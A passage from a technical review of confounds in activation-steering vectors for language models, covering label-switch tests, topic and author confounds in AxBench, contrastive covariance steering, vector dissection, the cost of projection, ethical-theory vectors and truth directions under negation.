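Yuan and Vlachos tried to fix this with a difference in means. The target set was 100 contradiction problems that the model got right after seeing worked examples in the prompt, and the baseline was 100 that it got wrong. Both sets contained the same kind of problem, so subtracting the means should roughly cancel the problem content. But every success ended in "contradiction" and every failure in "entailment", so the label was the most obvious difference between the sets.

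Adding the vector at layer 13 of the model's 16 layers, only for the rules that the model had been failing, raised accuracy on those rules to 100%. Always answering "contradiction" would have given the same accuracy.

To tell a repair from a label switch, Yuan and Vlachos proposed the cross-rule transfer test:

1. Find related rules on which the unsteered model is at least 95% accurate.
2. Apply the vector to all problems of these kinds, without restricting it to the cases that need it.
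3. Measure the loss of accuracy, and count how many of the new errors consist of the label that the vector was meant to encourage.
4. If accuracy stays at 95% or higher, treat the vector as a repair. If accuracy falls and the errors are mostly that label, treat it as a label switch.

The test problems have to use the same labels as the original ones. A vector that pushes the model towards "contradiction" would do no visible harm on trivia questions, where "contradiction" is not a possible answer. A standard check for side effects on unrelated tasks can therefore miss the problem.

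In this test, on 500 entailment problems, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, as already described. The model answered "contradiction" to 2 of the problems before steering and to 298 afterwards. The other 202 answers stayed correct, so the vector strongly favoured that label but didn't always change the answer. The vector from principal component analysis did almost as badly, with 44.2% accuracy. Vectors built from failures on MNLI reduced accuracy to 35.4% on MNLI problems that the model had handled well, so the effect isn't limited to artificial sentences.

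### The controls

Yuan and Vlachos also compared the vector with a direct logit bias, which adds a constant to the score of the wanted label without changing the activations. On three other reasoning benchmarks, with 100 problems each, the two interventions gave identical accuracies. On one of these benchmarks, CLUTRR, steering switched Llama from always answering "entailment" to always answering "contradiction", but its accuracy was 50% both before and after.

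The match between the two interventions is weaker evidence than it seems, because Yuan and Vlachos chose the size of the logit bias to imitate the vector, and any two interventions that flip every answer will have the same accuracy. The comparison does show that a crude bias could achieve everything the vector did there.

A more informative test varied when the vector was added. The model wrote out its reasoning before giving a label. Adding the vector only at the label produced 100% recovery, while adding it only during the reasoning produced none. The vector evidently changed the answer without improving the reasoning.

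The shuffled-label control is harder to interpret and adds little to the case. Yuan and Vlachos randomly reassigned the examples to "success" and "failure" and built a new vector, which also changed all the answers from "entailment" to "contradiction". They attribute this to the near-perfect overlap between success and answer label. But thorough shuffling should spread each answer label about equally across the two groups, so that the label mostly cancels in the subtraction. Their method rescales every vector to the same length, which could magnify any remaining label difference, but the direction of that difference would be random. They also describe the success set inconsistently, as contradiction problems in one place and almost entirely entailment problems in another.

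The results for different steering strengths contain a second inconsistency. Yuan and Vlachos write that no strength fixes the contradictions without damaging the entailments, but their table lists 100% accuracy on the original benchmark at strengths between 0.25 and 1, and a collapse only at 1.5, the strength they used. According to an appendix, these figures cover only contradictions, but the unsteered figure beside them, 69.6%, is the accuracy over both classes. If the table is right as it stands, a weaker vector might pass the cross-rule test. The collapse at 1.5 is well supported, but the results don't establish that it is unavoidable.

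Steering can also change the literal format of an answer. Before steering, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model produced almost no answers that the scoring program could read. Its own steering vector raised its accuracy on CLUTRR from 0 to 100%. Yuan and Vlachos conclude that the vector merely forced the model to write a label in the expected form. That can't be the whole explanation, because the problems were split evenly between two labels and the steered answers included both. The vector may have made the model state answers that it could already work out.

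### Would balancing have fixed it?

Yuan and Vlachos propose three remedies but don't report testing any of them. One is to balance the successes and failures by class, so that each set contains equal numbers of "contradiction" and "entailment" answers. Subtraction would then cancel the label and leave the difference between being right and being wrong.

Counterbalancing requires all four combinations of true class and given answer, but without help Llama labelled no contradictions correctly and only about 30 of 11,427 entailments incorrectly. Prompting can create the missing cases but may add another confound. The successes in the original vector already came from prompts with worked examples, so if the failures came from prompts without them, the vector also contains the effect of having seen examples.

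The second proposal is to swap the labels, which must be done within the dataset so that the same word means "follows" in some problems and "conflicts" in others. Yuan and Vlachos tried replacing the two labels throughout with "Yes" and "No" or with "A" and "B", but the model still failed and the vector still aligned with the labels. New words don't help if they coincide with success as closely as the old ones did. Even swapping within the dataset would remove only the influence of the particular word. The vector could still contain a general tendency to reject hypotheses, whatever word is used for rejection.

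The remaining proposal is to remove the label's direction from the finished vector. This needs no new data, but it works only if something useful is left.

The experiments by Tan and colleagues suggest that balancing the answer letters is necessary but often not enough, since the balanced letters still affected the results. The choice of layer may also matter. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) built vectors that make a reasoning model backtrack, and checked whether they simply raised the scores of words associated with backtracking. Vectors from later layers raised those scores and steered less well, while a vector from layer 10 made the model backtrack without raising them. But moving to an early layer is not enough by itself. When Yuan and Vlachos steered at layer 2 instead of layer 13, accuracy rose by only 15 percentage points, and 3,465 answers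 that had been right became wrong.

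## When does the vector capture topic or style, and can that be removed afterwards?

A vector captures any topic or style that is more common in the target set than in the baseline, for example because the two sets have different authors. Several methods can remove much of that topic or style from a finished vector, but they need information beyond the two sets' average activations, such as the topic's direction or texts about other concepts. They can also remove part of the target concept if it overlaps with the topic or style.

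### Planting a topic on purpose

Nobody knows how much topic an ordinary steering vector contains, so it's hard to tell whether a correction has removed it. Xenos and colleagues avoided this problem by adding the confound themselves to ten concepts from the AxBench benchmark.

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) test whether steering can work a concept, such as words related to fishing, into a model's answers to unrelated instructions. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any rating is low. Steering can produce odd answers, as in an example from Xenos and colleagues where the concept was accountability for one's actions and the instruction asked about quarterly profits. The steered model explained the percentages as "the accountability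 of each quarter's actions", and its ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give a score of 1.5.

Xenos and colleagues sorted the instructions into five topic clusters and built two training sets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and in the other, about 90% of the examples came from a single cluster. They subtracted a sibling baseline, the average over all the concepts, which cancels any skew that the concepts share.

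| Vector | Score, natural mix | Score, skewed | Cosine with topic direction, skewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sibling baseline | 0.565 | 0.306 | 0.849 |
| Sibling baseline, known topic direction deleted | – | 0.583 | 0 |
| Contrastive covariance steering | about 0.62 | 0.543 | 0.071 |

The skew lowered the ordinary vector's score by 46%. Deleting the topic direction restored the full score, so the topic caused the drop. But this fix requires topic labels, which people rarely have. Contrastive covariance steering (CCS), which Xenos and colleagues propose, recovered most of the loss without labels. CCS still did better on the natural mix than on the skewed one, so the data is worth fixing even if one plans to correct the vector.

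AxBench's standard training data contains an unintended confound of the same kind. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote the 72 answers that include the concept, while the model to be steered wrote the 72 baseline answers. Because the label always matches the author, the difference in means also includes whatever distinguishes GPT-4o mini's prose from the other model's.

The target and baseline instructions also differ in genre. The target instructions all belong to the concept's own genre (text, code or mathematics), while the baseline instructions are 70% text, 15% code and 15% mathematics. For a programming concept, the share of code is therefore 85 percentage points higher in the target set than in the baseline.

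This may explain why Xenos and colleagues got better steering when the baseline was the average over all concepts than when it was concept-free text. If all the concept texts have the same author, subtracting their average removes the author's style, while subtracting concept-free answers from another model leaves it in.

### Contrastive covariance steering

CCS starts from the sibling-baseline vector and keeps only the part along directions where the target's texts stand out more than other concepts' texts.

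1. Average the activations over the tokens of each text, then over the texts for each concept. Average the concept averages to get the grand mean $\boldsymbol{\mu}_G$, and subtract it from the target concept's average: $\boldsymbol{\delta}_t = \boldsymbol{\mu}_t - \boldsymbol{\mu}_G$.
2. For each concept $c$ with $n_c$ texts, compute a scatter matrix, which records how far its texts lie from the grand mean in every direction:

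$$\mathbf{S}_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i}(\mathbf{h}_{c,i}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_G)(\mathbf{h}_{c,i}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_G)^{\top}$$

3. Take the target's scatter and subtract $r$ times the average scatter of the other concepts, $\bar{\mathbf{S}}$. The weight $r$ sets how strongly to penalise variation in the other concepts: $\mathbf{A}_t = \mathbf{S}_t - r\,\bar{\mathbf{S}}$.
4. Find the $k$ perpendicular directions, written as the columns of $\mathbf{W}$, that make the trace of $\mathbf{W}^{\top}\mathbf{A}_t\mathbf{W}$ as large as possible. This trace is the target's total scatter along the chosen directions minus $r$ times the others'. The solution is the $k$ eigenvectors of $\mathbf{A}_t$ with the largest eigenvalues, so the method needs no training.
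5. Project the vector from step 1 onto those directions: $\mathbf{v}_t = \mathbf{W}\mathbf{W}^{\top}\boldsymbol{\delta}_t$.

In step 2, $\mathbf{h}_{c,i}$ is the average activation on text $i$ of concept $c$. For a unit vector $\mathbf{w}$, $\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{S}_c\mathbf{w}$ is the mean squared distance of the concept's texts from the grand mean along $\mathbf{w}$. This is large if the texts vary a lot along $\mathbf{w}$ or if they all lie far to one side of the grand mean.

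CCS treats a direction as a nuisance if the other concepts' texts spread out along it. For example, texts about fishing, textures and islands may each include both recipes and essays, so CCS heavily penalizes the direction from recipe to essay. The target feature should vary little among texts about other concepts.

The earlier worked example shows where this reasoning succeeds and fails. The target feature has length 1, an unwanted attribute at right angles to it has length 2, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Suppose there are many sibling concepts and CCS keeps one direction ($k=1$). The table gives the cosine between the resulting vector and the true target direction.

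| How common the unwanted attribute is | Before CCS | CCS, $r=1$ | CCS, $r=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of target texts, 50% of sibling texts | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.997 |
| 50% of target texts, no sibling texts | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| All target texts, no sibling texts | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The top row resembles the planted topic. The siblings vary in topic, so the method can identify the topic as a nuisance, and a larger $r$ removes more of it.

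In the middle row, the attribute occurs only with the target, and only in some of the target texts. The stock details in Claude's emotion stories could be like this, if many nervous characters wipe their palms and few others do. CCS turns the vector towards the attribute because the objective rewards variation that the target texts have and the siblings don't. Keeping two or more directions would leave the vector unchanged. No value of $r$ helps in either of the lower rows, because the siblings vary no more along the attribute than along any other direction.

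### How much it helps

Xenos and colleagues compared CCS with six other activation-steering methods on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They used AxBench and tests of personality traits, basic emotions and truthfulness. CCS scored highest in all 12 combinations of model and test, but the margins varied a lot. On AxBench, it beat the next-best method by about 0.3 points and the ordinary difference in means by 0.36–0.47. On personality in Llama, it scored 83.1 out of 100, compared with 82.9 for a method that transforms activations across several layers.

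CCS also had more settings to tune. The experimenters chose $k$ and $r$ separately for each concept by cross-validation, and the chosen values of $r$ ranged from 0 to 300. With $k=32$ and $r=1$ throughout, CCS still beat all six methods in 10 of the 12 combinations, but its AxBench scores fell by 0.14–0.19. The experimenters picked the best-scoring steering strength for every method that has one, without cross-validation, so the absolute scores are probably a little too high.

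An ablation that removed one component of the method at a time helps separate the effect of the baseline from that of the projection. Adding the projection raised the AxBench score by 0.28–0.36 over the ordinary difference in means, but by only 0.17–0.19 over the sibling-baseline vector. The sibling baseline therefore provides roughly half or more of CCS's total gain when it is added first. The gains from the two changes overlap, as one would expect if both remove the same confounds, such as GPT-4o mini's style.

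On a subset of 20 concepts, the method got most of its benefit from the first five to ten sibling concepts. The average score was 0.811 with ten siblings, 0.814 with twenty, and lower with fifty. Xenos and colleagues suggest that a large pool may add noise or include concepts that correlate with the target, in which case the penalty would also apply to the target.

The words the vectors point to suggest the same kind of cleaning. For a concept about date-related programming in Qwen, the top three tokens for the ordinary difference-in-means vector were "negotiations", "conditions" and "interests", while those for the CCS vector were pieces of code for handling dates. Xenos and colleagues chose to print two examples, this one and surprise in Gemma, where the ordinary vector already had "wow" at the top.

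Twenty-three people rated 296 answers without knowing which method had produced them, and their ratings put the five methods they saw in the same order as the language model's automatic scores. CCS won between 58% and 67% of its comparisons against each of the other methods. Its advantage came from getting the concept into the text, and it scored somewhat lower on fluency and relevance.

Prompting still scored higher than CCS on AxBench, where a one-sentence instruction to focus on the concept scored 0.97 in Llama and 1.03 in Gemma, compared with 0.78 and 0.84 for CCS. On the other three tests CCS beat prompting in every model, though only by half a point on personality in Qwen. CCS also held up better in 20-turn conversations on five concepts, where the share of replies that were both fluent and on-concept fell from 93% to 80% with CCS and from 91% to 71% with a system prompt.

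A cleaner direction alone may not close the remaining gap. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured how an instruction changes a model's activations and found large changes at some tokens and almost none at others. Standard steering adds the same vector with the same strength at every token, so they trained a small function to set the strength at each one. Their best versions compared favourably with prompting on AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead used labelled data to choose directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into a learned list of features. Their results on AxBench came close to those of a common fine-tuning method, but not quite to those of prompting.

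### Taking a vector apart

CCS produces a filtered vector but no description of what the filter removed. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) proposes Steering Vector Dissection, which breaks a difference in means into parts that a person can inspect. One test case was a vector for medical text. The target set was PubMedQA, a collection of biomedical research questions and answers, and the baseline was Alpaca, a collection of general instructions with answers.

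1. Run the model on both collections and record the activation at every token of the answers.
2. Pair each medical activation with the most similar general one in the same batch, as measured by the cosine, and subtract.
3. Train a small sparse autoencoder on these differences. It learns a list of 16 vectors and rebuilds each difference as a sum of a few of them, about four on average, with positive weights.
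4. Steer the model with each of the 16 vectors and have a language model describe how the answers change. Discard vectors that have nothing to do with the target set, don't reliably have the described effect, or duplicate another vector.

Step 2 automatically searches for something like matched pairs. An activation reflects both the current token and its context, so a good partner for a word in a medical answer is a similar word in a general one, and subtracting it leaves mostly the difference in context. Several medical activations can share one partner, so the average of these differences isn't exactly the difference in means. Even so, the 16 learned vectors can rebuild the difference in means with a cosine of 0.94 to 0.97 across the datasets, models and layers tested.

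At layer 20 of Qwen2.5 7B, four parts remained after filtering. Three were medical subjects: cell signalling and gene regulation, treatments and procedures, and diseases and their complications. The fourth was a style that made the model frame any topic in terms of research studies and findings. It comes from the choice of target set, since PubMedQA is about research. At layer 23 of Llama 3.1 8B, one part mainly made the model use the word "patients". Someone who wanted a model to sound like a family doctor would probably not want the research framing, but the difference in means includes it.

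Steering with the whole vector had scattered effects. Hiramatsu and colleagues applied it to Qwen on 128 general instructions and had a language model name the main concept the vector had introduced. The answers included mouse models, immune signalling and a rise in fuel consumption from heavy traffic. The average cosine similarity between text embeddings of the named concepts was 0.14 to 0.21 for the whole medical vector, depending on the model and layer, and 0.33 to 0.46 for its parts.

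Some of this consistency comes from the filter, which selects for vectors with reliable effects. To measure how much, Hiramatsu and colleagues skipped the autoencoder and put 16 randomly chosen differences through the same filter. Across both datasets, 13 random vectors passed in total, compared with 36 from the autoencoder, and those 13 were usually less consistent, so the autoencoder contributes too.

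It's less clear that the parts are the true components of the vector. On the second dataset, unsafe answers minus safe ones, using a list of 128 vectors instead of 16 raised the number of surviving parts from 7 to 33 and made the parts more specific. A different random seed gave similar but not identical parts. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a set of vectors, gave parts that were about as consistent but had different meanings, including climate change and neural networks for the medical vector. Language models wrote the descriptions, scored them and chose which to keep, with no human check. Deleting a part from the unsafe-minus-safe vector clearly changed the model's behaviour in some cases, so at least some parts matter for steering. The planted topic would be a good further test because the experimenter knows what the method should find.

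Even with a correct list of parts, the person building the vector has to decide which ones belong to the target, because that depends on what they want.

### What projection costs

The usual way to remove a known unwanted direction is to project it out, which means subtracting the vector's component along that direction. This also removes some of the target unless the unwanted direction is at right angles to it.

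Suppose the target direction is $(1, 0)$ and the confound's direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$, so that their cosine is 0.6. Projecting the confound out of the pure target gives

$$(1,0) - 0.6\times(0.6,\,0.8) \;=\; (0.64,\,-0.48)$$

The result has length 0.8. It has lost more than a third of the target component and also pushes away from whatever the second coordinate represents. A larger coefficient restores the length, but the cosine with the target stays at 0.8. In general, if the cosine between target and confound is $c$, the projection keeps $1-c^2$ of the target component, which is 99% at a cosine of 0.1, 91% at 0.3 and only 19% at 0.9.

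Projection removes the target's own component along the confound direction, however little of the confound the vector contained. If the contaminated vector is the target plus 0.1 of the confound, the right correction is to subtract 0.1 of the confound. Projection subtracts 0.7 of it, because the target itself contributes 0.6 along that direction. For a mildly skewed dataset, projection can therefore distort the vector more than the confound did. A balanced design avoids this because it removes only the part that comes from the imbalance.

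In the planted-topic experiment, deleting the topic direction did no visible harm, so the ten concepts probably overlapped little with the topic. But in the speech study, *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, the emotion vectors overlapped heavily with a main direction they share. The study removed none, half or all of each vector's component along that direction and rescaled the rest to the same length. The table gives the average probability that a separate emotion classifier then assigned to the intended emotion.

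| Intended emotion | None removed | Half removed | All removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 0.184 | 0.288 | 0.016 |
| Happy | 0.503 | 0.510 | 0.205 |
| Sad | 0.647 | 0.644 | 0.701 |
| Surprised | 0.139 | 0.044 | 0.031 |

Without any removal, speech steered towards anger sounded happy more often than angry. Removing half the shared component fixed that, but removing all of it left almost no anger. This is probably because energetic delivery makes anger hard to tell from happiness but is also part of how angry speech sounds. Steering towards sadness improved slightly with full removal, while steering towards surprise got worse with any removal. Since no single amount is right for every vector, one has to test several amounts for each.

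*Where Steering Signals Come From (2026)* reports a similar loss in text models. The paper links a direction in vectors computed from a model's answers to carrying out the wanted behaviour. Deleting that direction made steering consistently weaker. The paper did this to test whether the direction mattered, but anyone who deleted it after mistaking it for a confound would also weaken the steering.

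### Finding the direction to remove

The risk depends on where the unwanted direction comes from. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) builds vectors for reasoning behaviour by contrasting different moments in a model's chain of thought. Some of these moments tend to come at harder points in a problem, so the subtraction leaves information about subject and difficulty in the vector. To remove it, the paper runs the model on the questions alone, finds the directions that describe their content, and projects those out. The questions are a sensible source because they contain no reasoning by the model. The method still assumes that the target barely overlaps with these directions, and the paper acknowledges that any overlap weakens the vector.

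The neutral-text step for emotion vectors follows the same logic, because the directions it removes come from text without the target emotion. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) collects the shifts in activation for many combinations of emotion and writing task, centres them, and removes the main directions along which they vary, on the assumption that these reflect the task. This is riskier because the shifts also vary with emotion. In Claude's emotion vectors, the main axis of variation was valence, and removing an axis like that would remove much of the emotion signal.

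A slanted projection can remove an unwanted attribute while protecting the target. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, wanted to remove gender from a model's representation of people's biographies without losing information about profession, which correlates with gender. Their method, SPLICE, uses labels for both attributes to find a projection that removes gender but leaves the covariance between the activations and the profession label unchanged. In the two-dimensional example, a slanted projection could turn the contaminated vector back into $(1, 0)$.

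However, such a projection requires the target direction, which is what someone building a steering vector is trying to find. For a label with two values, the covariance between activations and label is the difference in means multiplied by a constant. SPLICE preserves this covariance, so applying it to a confounded dataset would leave the difference in means unchanged, including the topic component. It can remove the topic from a steering vector only if the target labels come from a second dataset without the confound, but then one could compute the vector directly from that dataset.

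### When no correction can work

Suppose every text in the target set is an ironic comment about politics, and every text in the baseline is a sincere comment about something else. If irony adds $\mathbf{d}$ and politics adds $\mathbf{u}$, the difference in means is $\mathbf{d}+\mathbf{u}$. That difference and every individual activation would be the same if irony added $\mathbf{d}+\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{u}$ and politics added $\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{u}$, so no method can distinguish the two cases from these activations alone.

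Any correction requires outside information. Deleting a known topic direction, such as politics, requires political texts without irony. CCS uses the sibling concepts, and it fails in the bottom row of the earlier table because none of the siblings has the attribute. Steering Vector Dissection could list irony and politics separately only if some texts had more of one than the other.

If even a tenth of the ironic texts are about subjects other than politics, and a tenth of the sincere ones are about politics, one can compute the difference between ironic and sincere texts within each topic and average the results. This cancels the topic's own contribution without projecting anything out, but the averages for the rare combinations will be noisy unless the dataset is large.

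## When does the vector capture a neighbouring concept or a whole category?

A vector captures a neighbouring concept when the target texts differ from the baseline in two ideas, which can happen even if format, topic and style match. For example, an instruction to reason like a Kantian combines a general request to apply an ethical theory with a specific choice of theory. If the baseline contains neither, the vector includes both, and the general request may make up much more of it.

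### Vectors for two rival theories

*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (Xu and Sun, 2026) studies two theories of ethics. Under Kantian deontology, whether an act is right depends on the rule behind it, while under act utilitarianism it depends on how much welfare results. A Kantian and a utilitarian may both condemn lying to a friend, the Kantian because the lie treats the friend merely as a means and the utilitarian because it reduces welfare overall. A vector for one theory should therefore change the reasons in an answer, even where the verdict stays the same.

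Xu and Sun used three open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3.5 9B) and 64 moral dilemmas from two public collections. In the baseline, each dilemma came with a neutral instruction to give a decision and briefly explain the reasons. In the target set, the instruction was to do this under one of the moral theories, and the prompt included a definition of that theory. Xu and Sun recorded the layer 20 activation at the last token of each prompt and averaged the differences between the two sets. The subtraction cancels the dilemma and the request for a decision with reasons, because both prompts contain them.

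### The competing-target test

Researchers usually test a steering vector against random vectors and against no steering. A "Kantian" vector that made a model invoke ethical principles of every kind could pass both tests. Xu and Sun's competing-target test instead compares a theory's vector with the one built in the same way for the rival theory.

1. Build a Kantian vector $\mathbf{v}_K$ and a utilitarian vector $\mathbf{v}_U$ from the same dilemmas with the same method.
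2. Steer the model with each vector on new dilemmas, and score every answer for both theories.
3. For each theory, take its score under its own vector and subtract its score under the rival's vector. The average of the two results is the specificity.
4. Repeat the comparison with written instructions in place of vectors, to confirm that the scores can tell the theories apart.

If $Y_K$ and $Y_U$ are the Kantian and utilitarian scores, the specificity is

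$$\text{Spec} \;=\; \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(Y_K(\mathbf{v}_K) - Y_K(\mathbf{v}_U)\big) + \big(Y_U(\mathbf{v}_U) - Y_U(\mathbf{v}_K)\big)\Big]$$

If the Kantian and utilitarian vectors both raise the Kantian score from 0.4 to 0.7, the first bracket is zero, so the increase doesn't show that the Kantian vector is specific to Kantianism. Averaging over both theories guards against one vector being stronger than the other. A stronger Kantian vector that raised both scores would increase the first bracket and decrease the second, so most of the error cancels.

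For each theory, the language model Qwen3.5 27B gave 0, 1 or 2 points for each of three criteria, which were using the theory's standard, applying it to the situation and supporting the conclusion with it. Dividing the total by six gives a score from 0 to 1. Xu and Sun set 1/12, half a rubric point, as the smallest specificity worth having. They concluded that a vector falls short only if the upper 95% confidence bound on its specificity was below 1/12, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none.

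### Prompting separated the theories and the vectors did not

On eight new dilemmas, instructing a model to use one theory raised that theory's score and lowered the other's. The specificity of the instructions was between 0.74 and 0.98, out of a maximum of 1. The vectors, however, moved both scores in a similar way. Xu and Sun tried three ways of extracting the vectors and two strengths in each of three models. Specificity was below the margin in all 18 cases, and every upper bound was about 0.05 or lower. They repeated the test with the mean-difference vectors on 24 more dilemmas. Across all 32 dilemmas, the average specificity was 0.02 in Llama, 0.01 in OLMo and 0.00 in Qwen.

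In one dilemma, a teacher who suspects a student of cheating can either follow the school's policy or falsify evidence. OLMo's unsteered answer scored 0.83 for both theories. It already contains both kinds of reason, that falsifying evidence is dishonest and that it could harm an innocent student. An instruction to reason as a Kantian changed the scores to 1.00 and 0.00, while both vectors left them at 0.83 and changed little except the closing sentences. The vectors had little room to raise scores that were already so high.

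At the lower strength, the two vectors produced identical answers for about a fifth of the pairs in Llama and OLMo and 59% in Qwen. Identical answers must get identical scores, so this evidence doesn't depend on the evaluator. But for most of the identical answers in Qwen, neither vector had changed the unsteered answer.

This experiment applied the vectors weakly. Even the higher strength was only a sixth to a half of the vectors' natural length, which is the size of the average shift the instruction produces at that layer. In 14 of the 15 cases Xu and Sun checked, the total change in the two scores was below 1/12. Two vectors that barely affect the output will pass any test of equivalence, so the results at full strength are more informative.

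Xu and Sun tested the stronger vectors on the same eight dilemmas and compared them with vectors for optimistic and pessimistic tones, which used the same neutral instruction as their baseline. The table shows the specificity of each pair.

| Pair of controls | Llama | OLMo | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory vectors, natural length | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Theory vectors, twice natural length | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
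| Theory vectors from instructions without definitions, natural length | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Tone vectors, natural length | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Tone vectors, twice natural length | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Written instructions, theories (with definitions) | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Written instructions, tones | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.95 |

At twice the natural length, each tone vector moved answers towards its own tone, and the pair recovered 25% to 40% of the effect of the written instructions. So the test can detect a specific vector when there is one. The theory vectors passed the margin only in OLMo, where both lowered the utilitarian score, the Kantian one by more. At twice the natural length, OLMo's answers also lost more quality than Xu and Sun allowed.

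The contrast between tones and theories is less clear at natural length. The tone instructions contained no definitions, so the fair comparison is with theory vectors built from instructions that only name the theory. Those score 0.03, 0.12 and 0.08, not far below the tone vectors' 0.05, 0.17 and 0.11. The gap is clear at twice the natural length, but the only theory vectors with results at that length are those built with definitions.

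### The shared part and the specific part

Any two vectors can be written as a shared part plus or minus a specific part:

$$\mathbf{v}_K = \mathbf{s} + \mathbf{d}, \qquad \mathbf{v}_U = \mathbf{s} - \mathbf{d}$$

Here $\mathbf{s}$ is the average of the two vectors and $\mathbf{d}$ is half their difference. If the vectors are equally long and their cosine is $c$, then the specific part, $\mathbf{d}$, makes up $(1-c)/2$ of each vector's squared length. The Kantian and utilitarian vectors had cosines of 0.85 to 0.90, so their specific part was 5–8% of the squared length. The two tone vectors had cosines of 0.2 to 0.5, which makes their specific part 25–40% if they are equally long.

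To find out what $\mathbf{s}$ represents, Xu and Sun compared it with the shifts from other instructions. It aligned better with the shift from an instruction to apply an unnamed ethical framework than with the shift from a non-moral paragraph of the same length as the definitions, so it isn't just the effect of extra text. The shifts from three more ethical theories also shared $\mathbf{s}$. The component shared by the shifts from an economic and a legal perspective had a cosine of about 0.7 with $\mathbf{s}$, which suggests that $\mathbf{s}$ represents an instruction to apply some named way of thinking more than an instruction to consider ethics.

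Xu and Sun conclude that such a vector sets the category rather than the member. The geometry is stronger evidence for this than the models' answers. No vector in the main experiment raised its own theory's score enough on the eight new dilemmas to count as useful by their criteria, so the answers show that the two vectors have similar effects, but not that either makes a model reason more theoretically. Three of the vectors had met those criteria, which included beating random vectors, on four earlier dilemmas, although their specificity was near zero. On the new dilemmas, these three lowered the scores they were meant to raise.

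Adding the shared part alone moved answers towards the Kantian side in every model, by a seventh to a third of the effect of prompting. Random vectors of the same length also moved answers that way, by about a tenth of the effect of prompting, and the shared part had a clearly larger effect only in OLMo.

### Subtracting one theory from the other

The obvious remedy is a sibling baseline. Subtracting the activations under the utilitarian instruction from those under the Kantian one cancels the shared part and leaves $\mathbf{v}_K - \mathbf{v}_U = 2\mathbf{d}$. Xu and Sun tested this direction by measuring how far it moved one theory's score relative to the other's, as a fraction of the shift that prompting achieved.

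At its natural length, the between-theory direction recovered about a tenth of prompting's effect. A random direction recovered about as much, but it was roughly twice as long, because $2\mathbf{d}$ is only about half the length of $\mathbf{v}_K$. Larger doses of the between-theory direction recovered between a quarter and four tenths of prompting's effect at acceptable quality, compared with at most an eighth for a random direction of similar length. At eight times the natural length, recovery was just under half in Llama and Qwen, but coherence or accuracy fell too far, and OLMo's answers ran on until they hit the length limit.

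The better baseline helps, but something else also limits the vector. Xu and Sun replaced the activation at the last prompt token, at every layer, with the activation from the same dilemma when the prompt included a theory's instruction. This reproduced the prompted model's probabilities for the next word, but over the full answer it recovered at most a tenth of prompting's effect. The rest of the answer evidently depends on activations at the instruction's tokens. The model can attend to these throughout the answer, but a change at the last token doesn't supply them, whichever baseline is used to compute the vector.

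These figures come from automatic scoring, not human ratings. In the main experiment, the same vectors fell below the margin when scored by a second evaluator, Claude Opus 4.6. But its Kantian scores correlated with the first evaluator's at only 0.22–0.34, and its scores showed no gain from some of the edits along the between-theory direction in Llama and OLMo. The finding that the theory vectors lack specificity is therefore more reliable than the estimate of how much the better baseline recovers.

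### Truth and negation

A truth vector should capture the shared part, rather than the specific part that was useful in the ethical case. The obvious way to build one is to subtract activations on false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in Japan", from those on true ones, such as "The city of Paris is in France". The two sets share a template and a topic, but classifiers trained on such statements often fail on statements containing the word "not".

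Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this failure with two directions. They approximated the activation on a statement as

$$\mathbf{a} \;=\; \boldsymbol{\mu} + \tau\,\mathbf{t}_G + \tau p\,\mathbf{t}_P$$

where $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average for the topic, $\tau$ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction $\mathbf{t}_G$ points from false to true in both cases. The polarity-sensitive direction $\mathbf{t}_P$ does so only for affirmative statements, and for negated ones it points the opposite way.

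Affirmative statements alone give a difference in means of $2(\mathbf{t}_G + \mathbf{t}_P)$, and negated statements alone give $2(\mathbf{t}_G - \mathbf{t}_P)$. If a share $q$ of the statements in each set is affirmative, the result is

$$\mathbf{v} \;=\; 2\,\mathbf{t}_G + 2(2q-1)\,\mathbf{t}_P$$

The $\mathbf{t}_P$ term therefore cancels only when half of the statements in each set are negated. Giving both sets the same share of negated statements is not enough, because data with only affirmative statements meets that condition and $\mathbf{t}_P$ still enters in full.

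Balanced attributes still cancel, but the attribute that needs balancing is the product $\tau p$. This product is +1 exactly when a statement names a city with its real country, whether or not the statement is negated. The direction $\mathbf{t}_P$ may therefore represent the close association between city and country that Marks and Tegmark tried to cancel by adding negated statements.

Bürger and colleagues estimated a general truth direction and a polarity-sensitive direction in Llama 3 8B on five of six topics and tested them on the sixth. The general direction classified both affirmative and negated statements with high accuracy. The polarity-sensitive direction was also accurate on affirmative statements but got almost every negated one wrong. Someone who tested only on affirmative statements could therefore mistake the polarity-sensitive direction for a general truth direction.

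### The mixture changes with depth and model

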